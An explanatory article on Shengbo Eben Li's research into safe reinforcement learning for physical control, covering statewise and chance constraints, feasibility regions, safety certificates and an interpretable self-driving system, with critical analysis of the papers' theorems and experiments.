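# Shengbo Eben Li on guaranteeing safety in learned control systems

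## Why safety on average is not enough

Shengbo Eben Li is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on automated driving, reinforcement learning and optimal control. He trained as a vehicle engineer. According to Tsinghua University's page *Shengbo Eben LI*, he received his doctorate there in 2009, was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan until 2011, and became a full professor at Tsinghua in 2020. Much of his group's research is about how an engineer could guarantee that a controller will keep a machine out of danger when the controller was learned by a computer instead of written by hand.

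A controller determines what a machine does next, usually many times a second. It takes in the *state*, a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. For a car, these numbers include its speed, its position in the lane, and the distance to the car in front. The controller then outputs an action, such as a steering angle or a braking force. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, and in a learned controller it is usually a neural network.

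Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the policy by trial and error. After each action the learner receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over time. A discount factor, such as 0.99 per step, usually makes later rewards count for slightly less. A second number, the *cost*, measures how unsafe each step is. It is often 1 if something unsafe happens on that step and 0 otherwise. A constraint limits either this cost or the state directly.

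The established alternative is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the machine to plan a short stretch ahead, carries out only the first action of the plan, and then plans again. Engineers can write safety limits into the planning problem, but the controller must solve that problem at every step, whereas a trained network only has to compute its output. Li's 2023 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision and Optimal Control*, treats RL as a combination of trial-and-error learning and optimal control, the branch of engineering that includes MPC.

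In this work, "safety" means only that the physical system stays within stated limits on things like distance, speed or altitude. In the textbook chapter *State Constraints and Safety Consideration*, Li (2023) equates a safety guarantee with solving a control problem that has hard limits on the state. Most of the other views below come from papers Li wrote with several colleagues, so they may not be his alone.

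### What an average can hide

The usual way to make RL safe is to limit an average. Write c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on for the costs at successive steps and γ for the discount factor. The policy should earn as much reward as it can, subject to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where d is a limit that the engineer picks, and E is the average over every way an episode might go, including where it starts.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021), which Li co-wrote, raises two objections to requiring safety only on average. A given starting state can be unsafe even when the average over all starting states passes, and the average doesn't show which states are unsafe.

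For example, suppose a policy has 100 equally likely starting states. It never crashes from 95 of them and always crashes from the other 5, and each crash has a cost of 1. The average cost is 0.05, well below a limit of 0.1. But a passenger who starts in one of those five states crashes every time, and could not have known this from the average.

Ma and colleagues plotted the expected cost from a batch of states for a system trained with a standard algorithm that limits the average cost. The distribution peaked roughly at the limit and spread about evenly on either side, so the average was acceptable even though about half of the states were over the limit.

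They could not simply demand safety from every state, because from some states no policy can help. A car that is too fast and too close to an obstacle will hit it whatever the controller does. They therefore call a state feasible if at least one policy keeps the expected cost from that state within the limit, and they impose a *statewise* constraint on the feasible starting states only:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | start in s] ≤ d, for every feasible starting state s

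In the toy case, the policy now fails the test if any of the five bad states could have been saved.

### A price for each state

One constraint per state means infinitely many constraints when the state is continuous. Ma and colleagues handle them with Lagrange multipliers. Training maximises reward minus the multiplier times the policy's excess over the limit. It raises the multiplier while the policy is over the limit and lowers it while the policy is under. Methods that limit the average need a single multiplier. Feasible Actor-Critic trains a second neural network that outputs a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state s.

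The training objective still averages over sampled states, since a learner has no alternative. In principle this is harmless, because averaging multiplies each state's constraint by the probability of starting there, and multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number does not change when it holds.

The prices carry information of their own, and the paper reads them in three ways:

- A price of zero means the limit is slack. The state lies well inside the feasible region and safety is costing no reward there.
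- A finite positive price means the limit binds. The policy would earn more if it could take more risk from this state.
- A price that keeps growing means no policy can meet the limit. The excess stays positive whatever the policy does, so each update pushes the price up again.

In one test episode, a simulated robot faced moving blocks, and the Lagrange multiplier was above the cut-off the researchers treated as infinite. The robot turned away and waited. After a block moved away, the multiplier fell to a moderate value while the robot went around some fixed obstacles, then to zero on the clear path to the goal.

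A state's Lagrange multiplier also rises when the policy has not yet learned to handle that state, so it can distinguish states where safety is impossible from those the policy has not mastered only once training has settled. Because a network never outputs infinity, these tasks used a cut-off of 2, which the researchers derived from the relative sizes of two gradients and call heuristic.

### What the experiments measured

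Ma and colleagues compared their method, Feasible Actor-Critic, with three that limit the average: Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and Lagrangian versions of two common RL algorithms, TRPO and PPO. In the easier tasks, three simulated robots had to walk under a speed limit of 1.5. Feasible Actor-Critic earned the highest reward on all three, with 1,318 against 1,303 for the runner-up on the first robot, 1,651 against 1,483 on the second and 2,121 against 2,017 on the third. These leads are small compared with the variation between training runs. Its average speed stayed under the limit each time.

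The harder tasks came from Safety Gym, a set of simulated arenas where a robot collects rewards among obstacles. The limit in these tasks allowed at most 10% of steps to be unsafe.

| Task and method | Reward | Unsafe steps | Test episodes over the 10% limit (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button, Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button, CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Point-Button, TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
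| Point-Button, PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car-Goal, Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal, CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| Car-Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Car-Goal, PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

The drop in the last column and the loss of reward on Car-Goal are both large. But five of the six baseline results exceed 10% even on average, so those methods missed the average limit they were designed to meet as well as the stricter one. Feasible Actor-Critic averaged near 6%, and any method that averages 6% will have fewer episodes above 10% than one that averages 11%. The paper does not include a baseline with its limit tightened until it also averages 6%, which would show whether the drop reflects more than a lower average.

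In the last column, an episode counts as dangerous only if more than a tenth of its steps are unsafe. Because 6.4% of steps on Point-Button are unsafe, many of its 97 "safe" episodes must still contain collisions.

The statewise constraint still limits an *expected cost*, but now for each state separately. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rate of 10% translates into a limit of d = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so a state passes if the policy's expected discounted cost from it is at most 10. If each of the 100 states in the toy case leads to a crash one time in twenty, every state has an expected cost of 0.05 and passes a limit of 0.1. The number of crashes is the same as before, although spreading the risk evenly does help the passenger in the unlucky state.

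The statewise constraint rules out violations only if its limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that the probability of any cost is zero. When all starting states are feasible, an average limit of zero has the same effect, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every one of them is. If a few starting states are infeasible, no policy can meet an average limit of zero, but the statewise constraint excludes those states and still applies to the rest.

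### Can the stricter rule earn more?

Ma and colleagues also claim a theoretical advantage in reward, and here two of their theorems pull against each other.

By Theorem 8, if all starting states are feasible, every policy that meets the statewise limit also meets the average limit with the same d. This is because if no number in a list exceeds d, their average doesn't either. The policies that meet the statewise limit are therefore a subset of those that meet the average limit. Because both problems maximise the same reward, the best reward under the statewise limit is at most the best reward under the average limit.

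Theorem 9 shows that it is at least as high, given some convexity assumptions that, according to the paper, "may be a little strong". Where both theorems apply, the two best rewards must therefore be equal, so the statewise method cannot achieve a higher one.

Even the equality is doubtful, because the proof of Theorem 9 uses a lemma that is wrong as stated. According to the lemma, minimising a jointly convex function of two variables over one of them leaves a concave function of the other. The standard result is that it leaves a convex function. For example, minimising x² + y² over y leaves x². A direct argument also supports the opposite ordering. Using a single multiplier for all states is a special case of using one per state, so maximising over the larger set of multipliers cannot lower the optimal value of the Lagrangian. Under the paper's sign convention, a higher value means lower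 reward.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Two starting states are equally likely, the cost limit is 0.1, and each 0.1 of cost incurred adds 2 units of reward from the first state and 1 unit from the second. Under the average limit, a policy can incur a cost of 0.2 from the first state and none from the second, for an average reward of 2. Under the statewise limit, it can incur at most 0.1 from each, for an average reward of 1.5. The whole purpose of the statewise constraint is to rule out such trades, so some loss of reward is to be expected.

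Feasible Actor-Critic's higher rewards on the walking robots probably come from its learning algorithm rather than its safety constraint. It reuses old experience from a memory buffer and builds on a different family of RL algorithms from the three methods it was compared with, so the experiment changed the learning algorithm and the constraint together.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* by rebuilding Feasible Actor-Critic and a Lagrangian method with a single multiplier on the same underlying algorithm. They are not members of Li's group and were promoting a third method of their own, so they had no obvious stake in how Feasible Actor-Critic compared with the Lagrangian method.

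| Task | Single price: reward | Single price: unsafe steps | Price per state: reward | Price per state: unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, speed limit | 897 | 27.2% | 979 | 1.1% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 232 | 0.03% | 214 | 0.02% |
| Quadrotor following a path | 241 | 5.8% | 218 | 6.3% |
| Moving among hazards | 12.3 | 2.5% | 9.7 | 1.8% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 0.77 | 6.3% | 0.92 | 3.5% |
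| Driving in traffic | 0.74 | 1.9% | 0.69 | 0.7% |

With the learner held fixed, using a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state lowers the rate of unsafe steps on five of the six tasks, though the difference clearly exceeds the noise on only two, the speed limit and driving. It also earns less reward on four of the six. This is roughly what one would expect from Theorem 8. Zhang and colleagues also found that Lagrangian methods, especially Feasible Actor-Critic, are sensitive to how fast the multipliers change during training. Ma and colleagues had acknowledged this sensitivity in their conclusion.

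### The case for accepting some risk

A limit on the total is appropriate for quantities that add up over time, such as energy consumption, the example Zhang and colleagues give. Collisions are different, but even for them, a limit of zero may be impossible for any controller to meet when the environment is random.

Li's group also worked on this problem. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) argues for *chance constraints*, which require the system to stay within its limits with at least a stated probability, such as 99%. A longer paper, *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021), argues that limits on an expectation are too weak for safety-critical engineering because violations may still occur about half the time.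 That is a rough figure for quantities that scatter evenly around their mean. If the quantity is instead 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, keeping its expected value at or below 0.1 limits crashes to at most a tenth of the time. Worst-case constraints hold under every possible disturbance, but they make a policy overcautious and need disturbances of bounded size.

Their car-following simulation shows how overcautious a worst-case controller can be. The learner's car earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car, and must keep a gap of more than 2 metres for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. The front car's speed varies at random, and the model allows it to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, while the learner's car can manage only 4. If the front car braked that hard for the full four seconds, the gap would shrink by more than 20 metres even if the learner's car braked as hard as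 it could. A worst-case controller has to leave room for this, although it would take forty random draws in a row that were each more than eight standard deviations from the mean.

The technical contribution is a way to set the penalty on risk during training. A plain Lagrangian method adds up past violations, so a policy that starts out unsafe drives the penalty very high. If the target is 99.9% and the policy has become 100% safe, the running total falls by only 0.001 per update, so the policy stays overly conservative for a long time. Peng and colleagues combine the running total with a term that depends only on the current violation, and they stop the total from growing while violations are large. In simulation, the resulting policy met both the 90% and the 99.9% targets and earned more reward than the plain Lagrangian method.

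They then put a policy with a 99% target on a real wheeled robot and ran it in five scenarios against a moving obstacle. In two of them, the obstacle swerved at the robot or deliberately blocked it. The robot got past each time, but five scenarios are far too few to verify a 99% figure. It would take about 300 runs without a failure to be confident that the failure rate was below 1%. The probability also refers to a model whose randomness the researchers set from experience instead of estimating it from data.

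Chance constraints of this form also have the flaw that Ma and colleagues criticized. Peng and colleagues estimate the probability of safety as the share of simulated runs that stay safe, pooled over starting states, so the toy policy with five doomed states counts as 95% safe and passes a 90% target. But a chance constraint can easily be applied to each state separately. If a crash has a cost of 1, ends the episode and is not discounted, the expected cost from a state equals the probability of crashing from it, and a statewise limit of 0.01 guarantees 99% safety from every feasible starting state. For a vehicle in real traffic, this seems a more sensible definition of statewise safety than the limit of ten units of expected cost used in the Safety Gym tests.

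### From expected cost to no violations

Most later work on statewise safety instead moved towards forbidding violations outright. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, define the problem by a hard limit on the cost of every step, rather than on the expected cost. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tutorial from Li's group, likewise requires limits on the state to hold strictly at every time step.

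*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which Li co-authored, states that constraints on expected cost fail to ensure zero violations, and it includes the group's own earlier method, Feasible Actor-Critic, in that criticism. Setting the cost limit to zero does not fix this in practice. The learner receives a cost of 1 only after an unsafe action, so it has to keep having accidents to know where they happen. A policy that stops having them gradually loses the information that kept it safe.

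Their replacement is a *safety index*, a function that rises as an obstacle gets nearer or closes in faster. The policy must lower the index whenever it is above zero and otherwise keep it from rising above zero, which gives a warning before any collision. They report no violations after training in any of their test environments, one of which ran a real vehicle controller on a simulated road. The method requires an engineer to design the index, and some available action must always be able to lower it. Zhao and colleagues, whose survey shares an author with this paper, list the method among those without a theoretical guarantee.

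Earlier methods limit the sum of costs over time, which can hide one collision among a thousand safe steps. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, again including Li, 2022) instead looks at the worst point along the future path and requires that even there the system does not violate the constraint. In a simulated task, a quadrotor had to trace a circle while staying within a band of altitudes. The trained policy never left the band and followed the circle closely wherever the band allowed, while a method that limited expected cost tracked the circle better but left the band. Yu and colleagues note that their method is safe only once training has finished. Early in training, it breaks the limit more often because it explores right up to the boundary.

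Both papers assume that the current state and action determine the next state, so the argument over 99% or 100% doesn't apply. From any given state, either some policy can keep the system safe forever or no policy can.

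## Finding the states from which a controller can stay safe

Before letting a policy control a machine, an engineer needs to know from which states the machine can stay safe. In the textbook's chapter on state constraints, Li holds that a learner has to find the policy at the same time as the region where it works. The region depends on the policy, because a car that brakes late can stay safe from fewer starting states than one that brakes early. The policy also depends on the region, because an action is acceptable only if it leads to a state from which the machine can still stay safe.

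Many RL methods train a policy, called the *actor*, together with a *critic*, a function that estimates how much reward the policy will collect from each state. Training alternates between updating the critic (policy evaluation) and using it to improve the actor (policy improvement). Li adds a third element, the *scenery*, which represents the region where the policy can stay safe, and a third step, region identification, which updates it. The textbook calls this design actor-critic-scenery and covers learners with and without a model of the machine.

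### A check that looks too few steps ahead

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which the group revised in January 2026, defines "the region where a policy works". Its main example is a car heading for a fixed obstacle. The state is the car's distance d from the obstacle, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the car can brake at up to 10 m/s². The reward is minus the square of the braking, which favours braking as little as possible. To stay safe, the car must never let d fall below zero.

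The tutorial calls this limit the *real-time constraint*, and it applies at every step, forever. A computer cannot easily check infinitely many steps, so the engineer gives the controller a substitute, the *virtual-time constraint*, which applies to an imagined future. The substitute may cover only a few steps or use a different function. It only has to be strict enough that any state that passes it also satisfies the real limit at that moment.

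Suppose the car is 15 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the substitute requires it to stay short of the obstacle for the next five steps. Under full braking it covers 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6 m, which leaves 6 m, so the state passes. The same state fails a ten-step check, because the car covers 15.5 m in ten steps and hits the obstacle on the last one. No action is safer than full braking, so the crash was already certain when the state passed the five-step check.

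A state is *initially feasible* if some policy can pass the check now. It is *endlessly feasible* if some policy can also pass it at every later step, whichever passing actions the controller chooses. That last condition matters because the controller picks the passing action with the highest reward, and that action may lead to a state where no action passes.

If the car starts 25 m from the obstacle, it can still avoid a collision, because full braking stops it in 21 m. But a controller that plans with the five-step check doesn't brake until the car is 9 m away, where full braking only just passes the check. One step later no action passes, and the car reaches the obstacle at 15 m/s. With a ten-step check, the car coasts until it is 19 m away, which is 2 m too late to stop.

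A weaker check therefore accepts more states at first but keeps fewer of them safe in the long run. The tutorial proves this for any two checks that are no stricter than the real limit, and its experiments with an MPC controller show the same pattern. As the check covers more steps, the set of states that pass it shrinks and the set from which the car stays safe grows. With ten steps, the two sets nearly coincide in the tutorial's plots. Full braking takes ten steps to stop a car from 10 m/s and twenty steps from 20 m/s.

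The *maximum feasible region* is the union of the endlessly feasible states under all possible virtual-time constraints. The tutorial proves that it contains exactly the states from which some policy can stay within the real limit forever. A check that is too strict can also miss part of this region by rejecting some of these states.

### Why MPC theory does not cover a half-trained policy

Control engineers have studied this problem for MPC under the name *recursive feasibility*. If an MPC controller has this property and its planning problem has a solution now, the problem will have a solution at every later step. The guarantee requires the controller to carry out a plan that satisfies the constraints. MPC does this because it solves the planning problem before it acts.

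A policy network outputs an action whether or not that action satisfies the constraints. A crash is avoidable from the state at 25 m, but a network that has not yet learned to brake will still crash. The MPC guarantee concerns whether the planning problem has a solution. With a policy network, the engineer also needs to know what that particular network will do.

The tutorial therefore defines initial and endless feasibility twice, once for a state and once for a policy in that state. A policy is endlessly feasible in a state if its own actions pass the check at every step from there on. The set of such states always lies inside the maximum feasible region. It also lies inside the set of states where the policy passes the check at the current step. That second set is much easier to compute and gives an outer limit on where the policy could be safe.

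This fills a narrower gap than the group first described. In the abstract of an earlier version, *The Feasibility of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues wrote that MPC theories consider only the optimal policy. In the revised text, the group acknowledges work on suboptimal MPC, which covers any plan that satisfies the constraints, even if a better plan exists. The remaining gap is policies that break the constraints they are being trained to satisfy, as every RL policy is likely to do early in training.

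### Three kinds of safety certificate

A controller can use a *feasibility function*, which is zero or negative inside a feasible region and positive everywhere else. It then only has to check where the next step leads, rather than many future steps. If the function is valid, every state that passes is endlessly feasible, which avoids the problem with the five-step check. The tutorial compares three widely used kinds of feasibility function.

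**Hamilton-Jacobi reachability**, which Yu and colleagues used, measures the worst violation on the whole future path. Let h(x) be the violation in state x, which is −d for the braking car, and let x′ be the next state after action u. The best achievable value satisfies

F*(x) = max{h(x), min over u of F*(x′)}

The inner part of the equation finds the action that makes the worst future violation smallest. The outer part takes the larger of that violation and the current one. A computer can start from a guess and repeatedly apply the equation to every state until the values settle.

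The equation has more than one solution, because any constant at least as large as the highest value of h also satisfies it. In practice, researchers add a discount factor, which leaves a single solution. The discounted values are never higher than the true ones, so a state that leads to a crash in the distant future can wrongly count as safe. This error disappears as the discount factor approaches 1.

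For the braking car, full braking is always the safest action, so the tutorial can write the function directly as F = −d + v²/20. At 15 m and 20 m/s, F is 5, which means the car would need 5 m more than it has to stop. At 25 m and the same speed, F is −5, so the state is safe. The formula is for continuous braking, but the simulation runs in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the car needs 21 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 20 m. A start at 20.5 m and that speed therefore counts as safe but ends in a crash.

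A **control barrier function** B is positive wherever the limit is broken, and in every state some action must satisfy a condition such as

B(x′) ≤ (1 − α)B(x)

B is negative in the safe region, so −B is a safety margin. In the braking task α = 0.1, so the car may use up at most a tenth of its margin per step. The tutorial uses B = −d + kv², where the engineer chooses k.

The group's zero-violation method keeps a function called the **safety index** at or below zero. Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka, both co-authors of the tutorial, proposed the index in 2014. In the braking task it is 0.12 − dⁿ + kv, where the engineer chooses n and k. Unlike the barrier function, it does not limit how quickly the car may use up its margin inside the safe region.

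Putting a speed of 20 m/s into these formulas gives the following comparison.

| Certificate | Distance needed to count as safe | Least braking allowed at 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability function | 20 m | none |
| Safety index, n = 0.5, k = 0.23 | 22.3 m | none |
| Barrier function, k = 0.05 | 20 m | about 7.6 m/s² |
| Barrier function, k = 0.5 | 200 m | state rejected |
| Safety index, n = 2, k = 5 | 10 m | none |

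With k = 0.05, the barrier function is the same as the reachability function and accepts the same states, but its constraint makes the car brake much earlier. If the car coasts for one step from 25 m, its margin falls from 5 m to 3 m. The reachability constraint allows this because the margin is still positive, but the barrier constraint requires a margin of at least 4.5 m. In the tutorial's experiments, the car slowed down well before the edge of the safe region under the barrier constraint, but only at the edge under the safety index.

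A certificate can thus be conservative because it accepts few states, as with k = 0.5, or because it limits how quickly the system may approach the edge. Early braking lowers the reward, but it may be worthwhile on a real car because the brakes and sensors never match the model exactly.

The values in the last row, n = 2 and k = 5, are a bad choice because the index then accepts the lost state at 15 m. They break a design rule that ensures the brakes are always strong enough to keep the index down, and in the experiment the car could not stay safe from some of the states the index accepted. The researchers chose α = 0.1 from experience and did not verify that it gives a valid barrier function.

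Writing a good certificate by hand is harder when the machine has more state variables. In the tutorial's other task, a unicycle with four state variables has to pass a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. A neural network trained to approximate the reachability function gave a much larger safe region than a handwritten barrier function. Part of this difference arises because the handwritten formula starts from a distance of 0.7 m, which adds 0.2 m to the obstacle's radius.

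Computing the reachability function exactly means no one has to write a function by hand, but the usual method divides the state space into a grid. With 100 points per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and six need a trillion. A neural network scales better but makes approximation errors, so the region computed with it may include unsafe states. Researchers can try to verify the network formally, but so far this works only for fairly small systems.

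### Raising reward inside the region and reducing danger outside it

In *Feasible Policy Iteration* (2023), Yang, Zheng and colleagues, again including Li, turn the textbook's three steps into an algorithm. They measure danger with the *constraint decay function*, F(x) = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the current policy first breaks the limit and γ is a discount factor below 1. F is 1 if the limit is already broken (N = 0) and 0 if the policy never breaks it (N is infinite). For a car that brakes fully from 15 m at 20 m/s, N is 10, so with γ = 0.99, F is about 0.90.

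Each round computes the policy's expected reward V and its danger F for every state, then changes the policy by a rule that depends on where the state lies:

- Inside the current safe region, choose the action with the highest reward r + γV(x′), among those that keep F(x′) = 0.
- Outside it, ignore reward and choose the action that makes F(x′) as small as possible.

The safe region cannot shrink under this rule. From any state inside it, the old policy's action leads to another state inside it, so at least one permitted action always exists. The new policy chooses only permitted actions, so it never leaves the old region.

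The second part of the rule makes the region grow. Suppose the current policy always brakes at 5 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs 41 m to stop, so a start at 40 m lies outside its safe region. One step of full braking takes the car to 38 m and 19 m/s, and from there the old policy needs only about 37 m. The updated policy can therefore stop in time from 40 m.

The tutorial uses this update rule to train a policy for the braking task and plots its regions during training. With a ten-step distance check, the policy at iteration 10 was safe only from a small region and crashed from high-speed starts. By iteration 10,000, its region was close to the MPC controller's. The regions approached the maximum under all three certificates, though the tutorial doesn't report their sizes.

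The certificates differed early in training. With the barrier function, for almost all of training, the policy passed the check in nearly the same states as those from which it stayed safe. The exception was iteration 10, which the tutorial attributes to too little training. With the safety index and the reachability function, the policy at first passed the check in many more states than those from which it could stay safe. A policy that hardly brakes can pass a one-step check while it is far from the edge and fail only when it gets there. An engineer who watched only the pass rate would therefore think the policy was much safer than it was.

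### What the proof requires

Yang and colleagues prove that the safe region never shrinks from one round to the next, and that the expected reward from any state already inside it never falls. If a round changes neither function, the policy has reached the maximum feasible region and the highest reward possible within it. With finitely many states and actions, this happens after finitely many rounds.

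The proof assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, and that the learner computes V and F exactly and finds the best action in every state. The first policy does not have to be safe. The policy will break the limit from a state outside the current region, and the learner uses such failures to work out F. The method therefore suits a simulator. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses the different problem of learning without any violations.

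The version for continuous states uses neural networks instead of exact values. The danger network's output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it never equals zero, and the researchers instead count a state as safe if the output is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, that corresponds to a violation more than 229 steps away. This threshold is harmless if every system that goes 229 steps without a violation can avoid one forever, but that is an extra assumption.

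Inside the region, the practical algorithm adds a penalty that grows without limit as the danger approaches 0.1. This keeps the policy below the threshold throughout training, without the Lagrange multipliers that Feasible Actor-Critic needs. Yang and colleagues say that the penalty preserves the steady growth of the region. The theorem does not cover trained networks, however. With networks, the claim holds only to the extent that the danger estimates are accurate, and an update meant for one state can also change the policy's action in another.

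### How it performed

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on four control tasks with known dynamics: following another car, keeping a lane, balancing a pendulum, and flying a quadrotor in a circle within a band of altitudes. They started each policy from a grid of states known to be feasible. In each cell below, the first number is the share of starts that led to a violation. The second is the return (total reward), scaled so that 0% matches an MPC controller with an accurate model and −100% matches a random policy.

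| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0% / −0.01% | 0% / −0.25% | 0% / −0.10% | 0% / −0.03% |
| CPO | 4.2% / +0.17% | 100% / −17.56% | 0% / −0.04% | 0% / −0.06% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0% / −0.20% | 0% / −0.22% | 0% / −0.59% | 8.9% / −5.81% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8% / −1.54% | 8.7% / −0.36% | 2.9% / −0.62% | 100% / −94.34% |
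| SAC with a barrier function | 4.2% / −0.07% | 0% / −3.84% | 8.7% / −1.34% | 31.1% / −28.43% |
| MPC ignoring the limits | 20.8% / +0.49% | 43.5% / +0.17% | 17.4% / +1.14% | 100% / +0.03% |

The researchers built their method on the RL algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC), so SAC-Lagrangian is the closest comparison. Feasible policy iteration was the only learned method with no violations on any task. On each task, though, at least one other method also had none and earned almost the same return, so the advantage of feasible policy iteration is its consistency across tasks.

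The zeros also come from few tests. The percentages are consistent with grids of about 24, 23, 23 and 15 starting states, or some 85 starts for each of three training runs. These tests could easily miss unsafe states between the grid points. The handwritten barrier functions led to violations on three of the four tasks, which suggests that they were poor certificates. The results therefore provide little evidence of what a well-designed barrier function could do.

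In four harder Safety Gym tasks, simulated robots had to reach a goal or push a box to it among hazards. The algorithm had close to zero violations and earned at least as much reward as the other methods. PPO-Lagrangian was also safe on these tasks but earned less on the two with the simpler robot. The true maximum feasible region is unknown for these tasks, so the experiment could not measure how much of it the policy had found.

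## A driving system designed to be explained

A self-driving car in city traffic has to choose a lane, obey the lights and deal with other drivers. When it does something odd, an engineer has to find out why. *Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Li's group built partly for this purpose.

They object to both of the usual designs. In one, a chain of modules predicts what other road users will do, picks a behaviour such as overtaking, plans a trajectory and steers along it. Each nearby vehicle adds to the prediction work, and the modules run one after another, so the computer may not finish in time. Engineers also write much of the chain by hand, and traffic keeps producing situations they did not foresee.

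The other design, end-to-end RL, uses a single network to turn what the car perceives into steering and acceleration. It is fast, but engineers must tune a complicated reward for each task, the output is hard to interpret, and the method has no explicit way to handle safety constraints.

### How the system picks a path and follows it

The system starts with several candidate paths that depend only on fixed features of the road. At the test junction, it had three for each manoeuvre, one per exit lane. Each path is a smooth curve defined by four points, so engineers can compute the paths in advance and store them in the car's map. Each path has a target speed but no timetable, and the car may depart from both the path and the speed to avoid traffic.

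For each path, the system then poses a control problem that includes the moving traffic. Over the next 25 steps of 0.1 seconds, the car should minimise

J = Σ [(xᵢ − rᵢ)ᵀQ(xᵢ − rᵢ) + uᵢᵀRuᵢ]

Here xᵢ is the car's predicted state, rᵢ is the nearest point on the path with its target speed, and uᵢ is the steering and acceleration. The matrices Q and R set how much each kind of error or effort counts. The car must also keep a safe distance from other vehicles and the road edge, and stay behind the stop line at a red light. The system predicts traffic by assuming that every other vehicle keeps its current speed and turns at a rate fixed by its route.

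The best path is the one with the lowest J. An MPC controller could solve all of these problems at every step, but each can have hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints. Li's group instead trains two networks beforehand. A value network estimates J for every candidate path, and the car chooses the path with the lowest estimate. A policy network then outputs the steering and acceleration for that path.

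Training minimises J + ρP, where P is the sum of the squared violations of the safety limits along the predicted route. The penalty factor ρ starts at 1 and rises by 10% at regular intervals. Squared violations are never negative, so safe states cannot offset dangerous ones the way they can under a limit on average cost.

Guan and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the best safe policy if ρ grows without limit and each stage of training comes close enough to its own optimum. In their experiment, they raised ρ in 20 steps, to about 6.7. When ρ is finite, a squared penalty usually leaves a small violation. Suppose the task cost is x², where x is the gap to another car, and the limit is x ≥ 1. Minimising x² + ρ(1 − x)² gives x = ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.87 when ρ is 6.7. In the driving task, though, the penalty term fell to roughly zero during training.

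According to the paper, the policy has no strict safety guarantee, because training covers only a sample of states and the networks only approximate the solution. The system therefore includes a *safety shield*. If the policy's action would break a limit within the next five steps, the shield substitutes the nearest action that would not.

Five steps cover half a second, and the full planning horizon is only 2.5 seconds. In a later version, the car can brake at up to 3 m/s², so it needs more than three seconds to stop from 10 m/s. Its plans, like the five-step braking check, end before the car could stop from that speed. The shield also relies on the same predictions as the policy, so if an oncoming driver suddenly accelerates, both will be wrong.

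### What "interpretable" means here

Guan and colleagues call the system interpretable because each network approximates a defined quantity. The value network should output the optimal cost of following a path, and the policy network should output the optimal action. MPC can compute both from the same equations, so engineers can check the networks against its results. Separating the choice of path from the steering also helps engineers trace a decision to one or the other.

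During one left turn in the road tests, for example, a fast vehicle came from the opposite direction, and the car slowed down and switched to path 4 to pass behind it. When a slower vehicle followed, the car accelerated to go ahead of it, and its chosen path changed from 4 to 3 and then to 2 as the vehicle approached. With an end-to-end network, an engineer would have seen only the steering and the speed.

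In the MPC comparison, the solver and the networks chose the same path, and their steering and acceleration followed similar curves. The networks took less than 10 milliseconds per step, while MPC took about 1,000. MPC is therefore too slow to check decisions as the car drives, though an engineer could replay a recorded incident through it.

Such a replay covers only the states in the recording. It also uses the same model of traffic as the training did, so even if the network and the solver agree, the problem they solved may not describe the road correctly. The solver's answer, which the paper calls exact, may also not be the best plan overall. A car in traffic can often pass either in front of another vehicle or behind it, and for problems like this the solver generally guarantees only a local optimum.

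The value network learns the tracking cost without the safety penalty, so a low value is not evidence that a path is safe. If the policy failed to give way on one path, for example, the car would stay close to that path and its target speed, and the value network would give the path a low cost. The network's estimate matches the optimal cost of the constrained problem only if the policy already obeys the constraints.

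Each network's inner workings also remain opaque. An engineer can see that path 3 has a lower estimated cost than path 4, but not which vehicle caused the difference.

### Tests with simulated traffic

Guan and colleagues ran 100 simulations at a busy junction with traffic lights. They compared their system with a rule-based planner and with a model-free RL policy, which learned from rewards without a model of the car.

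| Measure | Integrated Decision and Control | Rule-based | Model-free RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to pass | 7.86 s | 24.4 s | 6.73 s |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Red lights broken | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Decisions taking over 1 s | 0 | 13 | 0 |
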